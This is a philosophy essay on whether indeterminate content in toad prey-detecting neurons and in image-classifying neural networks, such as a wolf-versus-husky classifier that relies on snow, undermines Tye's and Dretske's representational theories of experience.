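# Indeterminate Content in Neural Networks and What It Means for Representational Theories of Experience

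## Why indeterminate content threatens the view that experience is fixed by representation

Representationalism is a family of views in the philosophy of mind on which what an experience is like for its subject depends entirely on what the experience represents. Michael Tye and Fred Dretske developed its best-known versions in the 1990s. They hoped to explain consciousness in physical terms by explaining experience as a kind of representation, and representation as a physical relation between a creature's inner states and the things around it. The second step faces an old difficulty, because one inner state can stand in the right physical relation to several things at once, and it is then hard to find any fact that makes it represent one of them and not another.

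The problem is especially clear in artificial neural networks, because engineers can record every number inside a network and still be unsure what the numbers represent. If such a network had experiences but nothing determined what its states represented, representationalists would seem committed to the conclusion that nothing determined what its experiences were like.

### Character, content and vehicle

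The *phenomenal character* of an experience is what it is like for a subject to have it. When someone looks at a ripe tomato in good light, her experience has a phenomenal character that would be different if the tomato were green. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Qualia*, Tye introduces the notion with two patches of colour in a paint shop, one bright turquoise and the other dull brown. Staring at the turquoise patch differs in phenomenal character from staring at the brown one.

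Her experience can also be accurate or inaccurate. As Tye puts it in *Nonconceptual Content, Richness, and Fineness of Grain*, there is a way the world looks to her. Her experience is accurate if the world is that way. If the thing on the table is really a green tomato under a red lamp, her experience is inaccurate. The *content* of a state is what it represents, and so what would have to be true for the state to be accurate.

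The *vehicle* is the physical or computational state that carries the content, in her case some pattern of activity in the brain. A vehicle need not have the properties it represents, and nothing in her brain is red and round. In *Experience as Representation*, Dretske draws a comparison with a book that contains a story about dragons but no dragons. He uses it to explain why a surgeon who looked into her head would not find the redness she sees. The surgeon sees the vehicle, much as someone who cannot read Chinese sees the characters on a page but cannot tell what the story is about.

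### The argument from transparency

The best-known motive for representationalism is an observation about introspection that Gilbert Harman published in 1990 and Tye developed. When the woman turns her attention from the tomato to her experience of it, she finds redness and roundness, which still seem to belong to the tomato, and no further quality that seems to belong to the experience. Philosophers therefore call experience *transparent*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Representational Theories of Consciousness* (2000) extends the point to hallucination. If she sees a real tomato on the left and hallucinates an identical one on the right, she is aware of the same redness in both places. If the redness on the left belongs to the real tomato, the redness on the right belongs to a tomato that does not exist. Tye adds that phenomenal character and content seem to vary together,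 so that changing the colour an experience represents also changes what the experience is like. He argues that the best explanation is that phenomenal character is simply a matter of what experience represents.

Introspection alone supports only the weaker claim that visual experiences have content, which few philosophers deny. To reach the stronger claim, as the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, he needs two more premises: that introspection would reveal any other relevant mental property, and that it reveals none. Critics challenge the second premise with the example of blurred vision. When the woman takes off her glasses, her experience changes, but the tomato does not seem to her to have become fuzzy. In *Tracking representationalism*, David Bourget and Mendelovici (2013) reply that a blurred experience leaves out information about the scene, so its content does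 change.

Shifts of attention are harder to handle. In *The Representational Character of Experience*, David Chalmers (2004) imagines two red points of light on a black background. When attention moves from one to the other, the experience feels different, but it is not obvious that it represents anything different. Chalmers suggests that it represents the attended light as more salient, and he keeps the hypothesis that character and content match in vision until there is strong evidence against it. That seems reasonable for vision. A match is less plausible for moods, since free-floating anxiety does not obviously represent anything.

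### What Tye and Dretske hold

Representing red cannot be enough for an experience of red. The woman can believe with her eyes shut that the tomato is red, and early stages of her visual system can register red without her being aware of it. Tye therefore holds that phenomenal character is content of a special sort: poised, abstract, nonconceptual and intentional. (The initials, with "content", give the theory its nickname, PANIC.)

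"Intentional" means directed at something, in the way a thought is about its subject matter, whether or not the thing exists. Content is nonconceptual when the subject can represent a feature without having a concept of it. Tye's example is a precise shade, red-17. A person can see that shade on a rose and later be unable to tell it reliably from red-18. She has no concept of red-17, even though her experience represented it. Content is abstract when no particular object is part of it, so two indistinguishable tomatoes, or a real one and a hallucinated one, can give rise to experiences with the same content. Content is poised when it is available to directly affect beliefs and desires, which is not true of content in the early stages of visual processing.

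In a 2009 book, Tye changed his formulation and identified the character of an experience with the qualities it represents, so that the character of an experience of red is the colour red itself. Speaks (2015) argues in *Is Phenomenal Character Out There in the World?* that this restates the standard theory in different terms. On either formulation, if it is unsettled whether a state represents red or something else, it is unsettled which character goes with it.

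Dretske holds that a system represents a property if and only if it has the function of indicating that property. A speedometer, for example, represents speed because it has the function of indicating speed. People gave the speedometer its function, and on his view evolution gave the senses theirs. Skokowski, in *Review of Naturalizing the Mind*, explains that Dretske distinguishes *systemic* functions, which a creature inherits, from *acquired* ones. Dretske assigns experience to the systemic kind.

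Dretske's account of content belongs to *teleosemantics*, the family of theories on which content depends on functions acquired through selection, learning or design. Tye instead ties content to what a state would covary with under *optimal conditions*. Both are *tracking theories*, which make content depend on causal, informational or functional relations between a state and the world. A philosopher can accept some of Dretske's or Tye's views without accepting the rest. Byrne (2002) points out in *Tye on Color and the Explanatory Gap* that readers can accept Tye's view of phenomenal character without accepting, for example, his theory of colour.

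### How tightly content fixes character, and what fixes content

Representationalists differ over how closely phenomenal character is tied to content. Some hold that phenomenal character is identical to the relevant content. Others hold only that it *supervenes* on content, which means that two experiences with exactly the same content must have the same character. Supervenience leaves open what character is and whether experiences with different contents could have the same character.

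This second gap matters when content is unsettled. If nothing settles whether a state represents one range of reds or a slightly wider one, then on the identity view it is also unsettled which of two characters the experience has. A philosopher who accepts only supervenience could reply that both contents go with the same character, so the character is settled. To answer this reply, a critic must also show that experiences with the rival contents would differ in what they are like. This is easy to show for red and green, but it may not be for closer rivals.

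Another division concerns where content comes from. *Wide* content depends on history or surroundings, while *narrow* content depends only on what is inside the system, so any exact internal duplicate shares it. Dretske's example of wide content is two physically indistinguishable photographs that are pictures of different people, who are twins. Tracking theories make content wide, and Dretske and Tye accept the consequence that two people with identical brains could have different experiences.

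Many philosophers find that very hard to believe, and Chalmers sets out the conflict as three claims that cannot all be true: phenomenal properties are equivalent to representational properties, phenomenal properties are narrow, and representational properties are wide. Ned Block rejects the first claim, and Dretske and Tye reject the second. Chalmers rejects the third, arguing that some content is narrow and that experience corresponds to this narrow content.

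### What a neural network is

An artificial neural network is a calculation with many adjustable numbers in it. Its *units* each take on a number, the unit's *activation*, for a given input. In a network that sorts photographs, the first units simply hold the brightness values of the pixels. Each later unit multiplies the activations it receives by numbers called *weights*, adds the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function:

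a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the incoming activations, the w's are the weights, b is the constant, and f might be the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The activations of many units together form an *activation vector*. This vector is the obvious candidate for a vehicle of content, if the network has any.

Engineers do not write the weights by hand. They start with random ones and choose a *loss*, a number that measures how bad the network's output is. If the network gives a photograph of a tomato a probability of 0.2 of being a tomato, a common loss is the negative natural logarithm of 0.2, about 1.61. At a probability of 0.9 it falls to about 0.11. Training by *gradient descent* consists in working out, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly, and then moving each weight a small step in the direction that lowers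 the loss:

new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

L is the loss and η sets the step size. The procedure runs over very many examples, whose range and frequency make up the *training distribution*. Language models learn in largely the same way, but they train on text instead of photographs, and their loss at first measures how badly they predict the next piece of text.

In one standard kind of training, the loss depends on the final output, and nobody specifies what a unit in the middle of the network should represent. Suppose one such unit activates strongly for photographs of ripe tomatoes and weakly for everything else in training. It might represent ripe tomatoes, red round things, or merely a certain arrangement of pixel values. If these always occurred together in the training photographs, the unit's activations during training fit each interpretation equally well.

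Internal duplicates of people exist only in thought experiments, but anyone can copy a neural network's weights and run the copy in quite different surroundings. On a wide theory, the two copies might come to represent different things.

### The argument

The threat to representationalism can now be put in four steps. T stands for whichever theory of content a representationalist prefers.

1. The content of an experience fixes its phenomenal character.
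2. The conditions in theory T, and nothing else, fix the content of a state.
3. A certain state of this network meets T's conditions for several contents, and no fact that is relevant according to T favours one of them.
4. So nothing settles which phenomenal character the network's experience would have.

The contents in step 3 are *candidate contents*, and they must differ in ways that would affect the character of experience. The conclusion concerns only what the network's experience would be like if it had any.

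Chalmers offers a close precedent for this argument in the human case. He supposes that someone's surroundings change, so that on a wide theory a state that used to represent red gradually comes to represent green. Partway through, it will indeterminately represent both. Chalmers asks what that phase could be like for the subject ("striped? superimposed?") and finds it hard to believe that anyone would pass through such a state. William Lycan, another wide representationalist, has suggested that perception involves much less of this indeterminacy than thought does. Chalmers replies that even a brief period of it raises the puzzle. The indeterminacy in his case is a stage between two settled contents, but in a network it could be permanent, since the state need never have had a single content.

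Step 3 is easy to confuse with weaker claims, such as the claim that a unit's content is unknown. Content is *indeterminate* when no fact makes one candidate correct over the others. Unknown content can still be determinate. The Chinese book, for example, has a definite story whether or not the person holding it can read it. So if researchers cannot say what a unit represents, that doesn't prove step 3 is true of it.

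*Imprecise* content is different again, because it determinately concerns a range of values rather than an exact one. On Tye's account of pain, for example, an ache represents damage at a vaguely defined place in the body, and it can be definite that the ache represents this.

Whether a system is conscious at all may also be unsettled, but that is a separate question. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tye writes that if a robot responded to damage as people do, through inner states that interacted as theirs do, there would be some reason to think it felt pain. Dretske's theory is less favorable to machine consciousness, since a network inherits no sensory functions from ancestors. The same difficulty arises for Swampman, an exact duplicate of a person created by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. Swampman has no evolutionary history, so his states have no biological functions,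 and on a teleological theory like Dretske's he has no experiences. That result is unwelcome but definite, whereas Step 4 needs a case in which a system has some experience but it is unsettled which.

Finally, philosophers who hold different theories may assign different contents to the same state without any of them finding it indeterminate. In Block's Inverted Earth thought experiment, scientists fit a traveller with colour-inverting lenses and move her, asleep, to a planet where every colour is reversed and ripe tomatoes are green. She notices no difference. After some years, green things regularly cause the inner state that red things used to cause in her. The state now represents green if its content depends on present causes, but it still represents red if its content depends on evolved function. Each theory gives one answer, so if either is correct, the state has a determinate content.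 A sceptic who claims that nothing makes either theory correct would need a further argument.

### Who rejects which step

Block and Christopher Peacocke reject step 1. They hold that experiences have qualities beyond their content, and those qualities could be determinate even when the content is not. David Papineau goes further, holding that conscious sensory properties are intrinsic to the subject and have no necessary connection to anything outside the mind. Naive realists such as John Campbell reject step 1 for the opposite reason. They think the tomato itself, with its colour and shape, helps make up what it is like to see it.

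Philosophers who think the explanation runs the other way reject step 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* describes the view that consciousness is the source of content. On this view, if a network were conscious, its content would come from its phenomenal character, so a gap in the tracking facts would not by itself make that character unsettled. Chalmers also denies that experience reduces to tracking, but he accepts that phenomenal and representational properties are equivalent.

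Rejecting step 2 in this way means giving up the rule that a tracking theory offers for working out which experience goes with which physical state: find what the state tracks. Bourget and Mendelovici doubt that the rule is right, but they think it may be the best motive for the tracking approach, because any other rule is so hard to formulate.

Tye and Dretske cannot use either way out, since they accept step 1 and a tracking version of step 2. They must deny step 3 or accept the conclusion. To deny step 3, they would have to show that optimal conditions, or functions, give the network's state a single content. The general form of their theories does not guarantee this. Whether the state has a single content depends on what the network's makers trained it to do, which examples they used, and exactly how the theory defines "optimal" or "function".

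## The toad's prey detector: one signal, several candidate contents

A toad is an easier case to start with than a neural network. Biologists have traced much of the pathway from its eye to its snapping at prey, and philosophers developed many of their theories of content with such animals in mind.

When a worm crawls past a common toad, cells called T5(2) fire rapidly in the toad's *optic tectum*, a visual centre in the midbrain. The toad turns towards the worm and snaps. Philosophers who accept this account in full still disagree about whether the firing represents food, a worm, or just something small and elongated moving along its long axis.

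### Stripes, worms and cardboard

Ewert, Borchers and v. Wietersheim (1978), in *Question of Prey Feature Detectors in the Toad's Bufo bufo (L.) Visual System*, compared how toads and single nerve cells respond to black stripes moving across a white background. They began with a square 2.5 mm across and lengthened it in steps, up to ten times. A stripe moving lengthwise resembled a crawling worm, and they called a stripe moving broadside an "antiworm". The twenty toads preferred the worm-like stripes and turned towards antiworms less and less as these got longer. OpenWetWare's *Bio154JM08/Toolbox/Lecture 9*, a page of course notes, describes the same kind of test with cardboard. Toads turned strongly towards a rectangle moving lengthwise but did not respond when it moved broadside. They approached small squares and moved away from large ones.

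Ewert and his colleagues wanted to know which cells' firing rose and fell in step with this behaviour. They recorded from 18 T5(2) cells in paralysed toads, and from five other types of cell. For worm-like stripes, every type correlated with the behaviour at 0.9, so those figures could not separate them. For antiworms the correlation was 0.9 for T5(2) cells, 0.8 for the best type in the retina, and between 0.2 and 0.5 for the rest. They also scored how strongly each type preferred a worm-like stripe to the same stripe turned sideways:

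D = (R_worm − R_antiworm) / (R_worm + R_antiworm)

R is the average response. D would be 1 for a cell that did not respond to the antiworm, and 0 for a cell that responded equally to the worm and the antiworm. T5(2) cells are selective, but Ewert and colleagues found no cells that responded to only one shape.

In *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads*, Ewert describes later recordings from freely moving toads. When a worm-like stripe came into view, a T5(2) cell's firing rose steeply, and the toad turned just after the peak. An antiworm produced one or two impulses, and the toad stayed still. When the researchers destroyed a neighbouring region that normally inhibits the tectum, the cells fired in strong bursts and the toads treated any moving object as prey. Electrically stimulating the layer that contains these cells triggers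 prey-catching even when no prey is present.

Ewert thinks "prey detector" is a better name for the cells than "worm detector", because beetles, woodlice and millipedes also have the right shape and movement. This is a reason to doubt that the firing represents worms in particular. But it doesn't show whether the firing represents food or a shape, because "prey" in these experiments means whatever toads try to catch, including stripes.

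Here, *wormlike* means small, elongated and moving along its long axis. A strip of cardboard can be wormlike without being a worm or food, and a worm lying still is food but is not wormlike. In a toad's natural surroundings, being wormlike, being a worm and being food often occur together, but not always. In *Configurational pattern discrimination in toads*, Wang and Ewert mention that a toad might keep approaching leaves moving in the wind or objects floating on water if it did not get used to them.

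### The disjunction problem

On the simplest causal theory, a state represents whatever causes it. Worms cause T5(2) cells to fire, but so do beetles and strips of cardboard. The firing would then represent "worm or beetle or strip of cardboard", along with any other cause, and a toad that snaps at cardboard would have made no mistake. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*. To solve it, a theory has to explain why some causes belong to the content and others are sources of error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) points out that explaining how error is possible and explaining what fixes content are therefore not separate tasks.

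Fodor's own solution, *asymmetric dependence*, was to ask which causal connections depend on which. Someone might mistake a small fox for a cat in poor light. Foxes would not trigger her thought "cat" unless cats did, but cats would still trigger it even if foxes never did. On Fodor's account, this one-way dependence makes her thought about cats.

Worms make the toad's cells fire because worms are wormlike. If wormlike things stopped having this effect, crawling worms would stop having it too. If worms rolled themselves into balls, they would no longer make the cells fire, but cardboard strips still would. The connection with worms therefore depends on the connection with wormlike things, but not the reverse, and the same reasoning applies to food. On Fodor's theory, then, the content is "wormlike", and a toad that snaps at cardboard represents it correctly.

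This result relies on Fodor counting only dependence between the connections as they are now. Historically, the connection with wormlike things depends on food, because toads would probably not have evolved such cells if wormlike things had never been food. Even with this restriction, his method seems to imply that the cells represent the pattern of light on the retina rather than the worm, a difficulty that arises again with the colour-sorting network.

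### Dretske's indicator functions

Dretske relies on history. On his definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, a state *indicates* a condition only if the condition obtains and its probability, given the state and certain background conditions, is 1. A state therefore cannot indicate something false, but it can misrepresent, because it can have the function of indicating something and fail to do so, just as a heart can fail to pump.

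Dretske's basic theory leaves at least two candidates for what T5(2) cells have the function of indicating, namely something wormlike and food. When the cells fire in a healthy toad, something wormlike is very probably there. Food is less certain, because of the leaves, so "wormlike" seems the better candidate. But Dretske's definition takes background conditions for granted, and if one of them is that wormlike things in the toad's habitat are food, the firing indicates food as well. Natural selection does not settle the question either. The cells helped the toad's ancestors survive by responding to wormlike things and thereby bringing in food, and both facts help explain why toads have them.

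Dretske saw this difficulty in some ocean bacteria, which contain tiny magnets that steer them down into oxygen-free mud. He could find no reason to say that the magnets' function was to indicate the mud rather than magnetic north. In 1986 he proposed that only a creature able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing has determinate content, but he later seems to have dropped this as a general requirement.

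Keeping it would have been awkward for his theory, which ties experience to inherited functions rather than learned ones. The toad's preference for wormlike things looks inherited, since Ewert reports that young toads have it after metamorphosis, before they have caught anything.

### What the consumer needs and what the producer responds to

Ruth Millikan distinguishes the *producer* of the toad's signal, the visual system, from its *consumer*, the motor system. On her theory, the signal's content is the condition that must hold for the consumer to do its job in the way that explains its past success. The motor system's job is to feed the toad. When snapping helped ancestral toads survive, the signal coincided with food, so the signal represents food, and a signal triggered by cardboard is an error. Oxygen was also necessary, but it is present whether or not the cells fire, so Millikan's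 defenders can exclude it from the content.

Millikan's theory has more trouble keeping the content from becoming too specific. An infected worm would not have helped an ancestral toad, and neither would a healthy worm with a crow standing beside it. Neander objects that, on this theory, the content should then be something like "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan replies that the visual system would have to be sensitive to something that carried all this information, and it isn't. Manolo Martínez disputes this, arguing that such systems can, in the relevant sense, detect very specific conditions. If he is right, Millikan's theory excludes "wormlike" but leaves several versions of "food" as candidates.

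A story by Paul Pietroski illustrates the consequences for experience. Creatures called kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. They enjoy this state, so they climb a hill each morning to see the red sunrise. The mutation spreads only because the climb happens to keep them away from predators that hunt in the valley. On Millikan's theory, the brain state represents the absence of predators, and she accepts this. Pietroski finds it absurd, since kimu would happily run into a crowd of predators to reach a red flag. Millikan's theory is only about content, but a representationalist about experience who adopted it would also have to say that a kimu enjoying the sunrise has no experience of red.

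Karen Neander instead looks at the producer. On her theory a sensory state represents what the visual system has the function of responding to. She therefore needs a way to say which of a worm's many properties the system responds to. Balthazar, in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, sets out her test. An event causes an effect in virtue of being D, and not in virtue of being Q, if and only if:

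1. the event causes the effect;
2. if it had been D but not Q, the effect would still have occurred;
3. if it had been Q but not D, the effect would not have occurred.

Let D be "wormlike" and Q be "food". The cells fire when a worm crawls past, so the first condition holds. They also fire at a strip of cardboard moving lengthwise, which is wormlike but isn't food, so the second holds. They would not fire at food that isn't wormlike, such as a worm lying still, so the third holds. The same is true if Q is "worm", so in both cases the cells fire because the thing is wormlike.

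The test only concerns causes. To draw a conclusion about content, Neander adds that natural selection cannot have favoured a visual system for a sensitivity it never had. Ancestral toads could not see nutritional value, so responding to it is not a function of their descendants' visual systems. On her account, the content is "wormlike", so a healthy toad does not misrepresent wormlike cardboard. A toad with brain damage can still misrepresent, for example when it snaps at an experimenter's hand.

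On Neander's theory, the kimu's state represents red, which suits a representationalist much better. But this result depends on her requirement that the represented property cause the state. If the state only needed to have the function of occurring together with a property, "food" would again be a candidate content for the toad, and "no predators" for the kimu. The theory also leaves open how long and thin something must be to count as wormlike, because the cells' response falls off gradually, though that may only make the content imprecise.

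So the toad that snaps at cardboard is wrong according to Millikan and right according to Neander and Fodor, and Dretske's basic theory doesn't settle which. Other philosophers have proposed different contents for the similar case of a frog catching flies. Nicholas Agar combines the candidates into "small, dark, moving frog food". Martínez prefers the natural kind, "fly", but the equivalent for the toad would be "worm", which is unconvincing because toads catch too many other animals.

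### Can a representationalist live with several contents?

Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, argues that the indeterminacy may not need resolving. Philosophers cannot agree on which content a correct theory should assign to the frog's signal, and he thinks the best explanation is that no single answer is correct. Neander is right about what triggers the signal, and Millikan is right about what makes the resulting behaviour worthwhile. They disagree only about which of these to call "the content". Bergman would say that the signal has several contents, including both of these.

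The disagreement is not very strong evidence by itself, since philosophers disagree about many questions that may well have answers. But Bergman also argues that there is no neutral standard. "Food" does better if content is meant to make sense of behaviour, while "wormlike" does better if it is meant to reflect what the animal can tell apart. He adds that the indeterminacy has limits, since nobody thinks the frog's signal represents distant helicopters.

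Bergman originally defended indeterminate content by comparing it to vague words such as "bald", which are useful despite having no sharp boundary. *Living with semantic indeterminacy* (Bergman 2024) mostly withdraws the comparison, because a representation with several contents definitely meets the conditions for each of them, whereas it is unclear whether a vague word meets the condition for any particular precise meaning. He now bases his defence on three jobs that philosophers give to content: setting a standard of correctness, making sense of behaviour, and saying what a state carries information about. Several contents can share these jobs as long as they do not contradict one another. In the toad's case, "wormlike" better describes what the firing indicates, while "food" better explains why snapping makes sense.

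Bergman allows that if content has other jobs, they must be considered too. For a representationalist, one such job is to determine what an experience is like. Suppose that toads are conscious and that T5(2) firing contributes to their experience. The representationalist could say that all the contents of the firing together determine the experience's character. The toad would then have one definite experience of something as both wormlike and food, perhaps as a person might see a tomato as both red and edible. But the least restrictive version of teleosemantics that Bergman considers also admits the image on the retina as a content, and he leaves open whether to accept this. If it is a content, the toad's experience would also present the image on its own retina, which is hard to believe.

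Alternatively, the representationalist could say that only some contents affect the character of experience. If sensory experience presents only things like shape, colour and movement, "wormlike" would count and "food" would not. This would settle the character while leaving the content indeterminate. But the representationalist would have to defend this rule independently, because on Bergman's view both contents are equally real, and nothing in his theory makes either one the content the toad experiences.

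The representationalist cannot treat the choice of content as a matter of convenience. Bergman suggests that researchers may choose the content that suits their purposes, such as "wormlike" for studying vision and "food" for studying survival. That is a sensible account of how biologists talk, but what a toad's experience is like can't depend on what a biologist is studying. Content that is precise enough to guide action isn't sufficient either, because a signal could be good enough for catching worms and still leave open which experience goes with it. Piccinini (2022), in *Situated Neural Representations*, argues that neural content is "determinate enough" for the system's purposes, but he explicitly sets consciousness aside.

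Bergman does think that human beliefs have determinate contents. A belief can arise from many kinds of evidence and lead to many kinds of action, so no single trigger or successful action can supply its content. Learning can also help settle what a signal represents. If a frog learned to ignore pellets from an air gun, it would be more natural to say that it had got better at recognising food than that it had started missing things it used to represent correctly. Ewert reports that toads fed by hand do learn, and lose some of their usual selectivity for wormlike things. By the same reasoning, this is some evidence that the toad's signal represents food. It isn't conclusive, since learning might change what the signal represents instead of revealing what it represented all along, as Peter Schulte pointed out to Bergman.

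### Swampman

Dretske, Millikan and Neander all make content depend on the past. Donald Davidson's Swampman, an accidental duplicate of Davidson, has no past, so on these theories his brain states represent nothing, even though Davidson's friends notice no difference. An accidental duplicate of a toad would snap at worms, and its T5(2) cells would fire normally, but on these theories they wouldn't represent food or anything else. Fodor's theory could still assign the cells the content "wormlike", because the connections it relies on would be in place.

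For a representationalist, the result extends to experience. Many philosophers think whether someone is conscious now depends only on what is happening inside them now. If so, Swampman has experiences from his first moment. If he has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that something is red, and that is already a representation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Neander and Papineau can reply that a being could be conscious without representing anything. Dretske cannot, because he thinks experience is a kind of representation, so he accepts that Swampman has no experiences.

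His defenders can say that our intuitions about Swampman are unreliable. In nature, anything as intricately organised as an eye has a history of selection, so we automatically credit Swampman's eyes with functions they lack. This is fairly persuasive about eyes but less so about pain, because someone who watches Swampman burn his hand and scream is unlikely to be reassured by learning that he has no history of selection. Unlike Swampman, a trained network has a history, which may be enough to give it functions, as the game-playing agent will show.

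Bence Nanay instead defines functions without reference to history. He holds that a part of an organism has a function if performing it would help the organism survive and reproduce. The accidental toad's cells would then have functions, so their signal could have content. But the toad would benefit from a signal that carried information about food and also from one that carried information about wormlike things, so Nanay's definition does not by itself determine which of the two the signal represents.

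## An image classifier: which conditions count as optimal

Tye's theory of content relies on history less heavily than Dretske's, because its central notion is covariation. Bourget and Mendelovici give the definition from his 2000 book. A state S of a creature represents that P just in case, if conditions were optimal:

1. S would occur in the creature if and only if P were the case;
2. S would occur because P was the case.

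A toad's prey cells fire at cardboard in a laboratory. If laboratory conditions aren't optimal for toads, cardboard need not be part of what the firing represents. This is Tye's answer to the disjunction problem, and it works only if he can say which conditions are optimal without first assuming what the firing represents.

Pautz (2006), in *Sensory Awareness Is not a Wide Physical Relation*, quotes Tye's account of optimal conditions for evolved creatures. For vision, the parts of the visual system must work as they evolved to, in the kind of surroundings they evolved for. Pautz adds that the creature's behaviour may also have to suit its surroundings. Tye could then deny that conditions were optimal for someone whose wiring made him treat square things as round.

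In 1998 Tye proposed that for a creature that did not evolve, such as Swampman, optimal conditions are those in which it has settled, provided that it functions well there for long enough. He later agreed with Dretske that Swampman has no experiences. Bourget and Mendelovici find Tye's attempt to deal with both Swampman and Inverted Earth implausibly ad hoc.

An artificial network fits neither description neatly. It isn't an accident, but its makers don't design its inner states one by one either.

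### Four meanings of "optimal"

Suppose a network is trained to sort photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. Snow appears in 480 of its 500 training pictures of wolves and in 20 of its 500 training pictures of huskies. Suppose the network learns to answer "wolf" whenever there is snow and "husky" otherwise. It is then right about 480 wolves and 480 huskies, or 96% of the training pictures. Let W be the state in which it answers "wolf".

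If optimal conditions are those of training, W represents snow. It occurs for all 500 pictures with snow and for none of the 500 without. "Wolf" fails clause 1, because W occurs for 20 huskies and doesn't occur for 20 wolves. The high score makes no difference, since the clause requires W to occur if and only if there is a wolf. A defender of "wolf" could dismiss those 40 pictures as abnormal, and W would then occur exactly when there was a wolf. But it would still occur because of the snow, so "wolf" would fail clause 2.

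Clause 2 does less to distinguish snow from properties that closely accompany it. If snow is the only pale ground in the training pictures, "pale ground" fits them as well as "snow" does. The makers could distinguish the two with a *test set*, a collection of pictures they keep out of training. If it included wolves and huskies on white beaches, and W occurred for those too, the test would rule out "snow" but not "pale ground". A test set without beaches would rule out neither, even though the network would be the same.

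Real test sets give conflicting results in this way. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), a paper on explaining classifiers' answers, describes a program that learned to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It scored 94.0% on messages from the same source but only 57.3% on new web pages, because the messages contained headers and authors' names that gave away the topic. After the researchers removed many of these clues and retrained the program, it scored 88.6% on the messages and 69.0% on the web pages. Nothing in Tye's definition makes the web pages the optimal conditions, though engineers have good reasons to care more about them.

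The makers' intentions give a more familiar answer. They wanted a wolf detector, so W represents wolves, and the network makes 40 mistakes. The difficulty is again clause 2, since wolves cause W only through the snow around them. To get the content "wolf", Tye would have to consider how the network would behave if it worked as its makers hoped. He can say something similar about a damaged eye, but other eyes have worked properly, while no version of this network has ever detected wolves. Oddly, this answer also implies that if two teams trained identical networks on identical pictures, one hoping to find wolves and the other snow, the networks' experiences would differ.

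Suppose instead that conditions are optimal when the network succeeds. If W represents wolves, the network succeeds on 960 pictures, and in those pictures W occurs exactly when there is a wolf. If W represents snow, it succeeds on all 1,000, and W occurs exactly when there is snow. Whichever hypothesis we assume, it fits the conditions that then count as optimal, so using success to choose between the hypotheses would be circular.

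Robert Cummins makes a more general form of this objection in *Covariance II*. A cat reliably causes the thought "cat" only in someone who attends properly and draws the right inferences from what she knows, so a full description of the ideal conditions would already mention what her other states represent. A philosopher could avoid mentioning this by pointing to an occasion when a cat did cause the thought and calling conditions like those ideal. Cummins compares that to defining caloric, the supposed substance of heat, as whatever increases in a pan of water on a lit stove, which identifies caloric without explaining what it is.

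Some definitions of success avoid circularity. One theory that Pautz lists ties content to whatever must be present for a creature's actions to satisfy its desires, but a classifier has no obvious desires. Engineers count an output as a success when it matches the picture's label, which anyone can check without a theory of content. But people chose the labels, so this definition again depends on the makers' intentions.

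### What classifiers have turned out to use

Engineers call it *shortcut learning* when a network learns to use a feature that works in training but isn't the one they wanted. In the snow example, which comes from *Why Should I Trust You?*, the researchers picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They trained a simple classifier on features from Inception, an existing Google image network. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

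The researchers made this classifier bad on purpose to find out whether people would notice. After seeing ten of its answers, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted it, and 12 suggested it might be using the background. After the researchers showed them which parts of each picture had influenced the answer, only 3 trusted it, and 25 mentioned the background. The study is therefore evidence about people more than about what networks learn when the training pictures aren't rigged. It is still a useful case for Tye's theory, because the researchers' description of the trigger, "snow (or light background at the bottom)", covers two candidate contents.

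Networks also learn shortcuts without such help, and *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) explains why. Suppose the wolf network gives each of its snow-based answers a probability of 0.96. The loss is about 0.04 for each of the 960 pictures it gets right and 3.22 for each of the other 40, so the average is

0.96 × 0.04 + 0.04 × 3.22 ≈ 0.17

Guessing would give a loss of 0.69. The 960 pictures now put little pressure on the network to learn anything about wolves themselves, and about three quarters of the remaining loss comes from the other 40. A network in this position tends to fit those 40 one by one, using accidental details of each picture.

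If it does, "training conditions" could mean either the 1,000 training pictures or new pictures from the same source. On the training pictures, W would occur for every wolf and no husky, so clause 1 would favour "wolf". On new pictures, W would still depend mostly on whether there is snow. Clause 2 would exclude "wolf" in both cases, since accidental details of a photograph aren't wolves either. But "snow" would no longer fit the training pictures exactly, and it isn't clear that any single content would.

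Earlier work on *texture bias* raised a different question about causes. In a 2019 paper, Robert Geirhos and colleagues compared people with networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each test picture combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When an answer matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time, and ResNet-50, a standard network, about 22%.

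Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the textures filled the background as well as the object, and also contained colours and pieces of outline. They add that people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape. They instead removed one cue at a time from 800 photographs and compared the networks' results with those of twenty people. When they smoothed away texture, ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy. It kept 83% when they cut each picture into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the squares, which destroys the overall shape. With a six-by-six grid, which also breaks up local shapes, it kept only 28%, compared with 76% for people and 62% for a ResNet-50 with more modern training. Networks for medical images depended more on colour, and those for satellite and aerial images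 more on texture.

In ordinary photographs a cat's shape and texture occur together, so clause 1 allows both as contents. Applying clause 2 requires artificial pictures that separate them, and the two methods of separating them gave different results. This disagreement alone doesn't make the content indeterminate, since removing cues may be the better way to measure. But even a perfect measurement could show that a state depends on local shape, texture and colour in varying proportions, and clause 2 doesn't specify how large a share of the cause a property must have.

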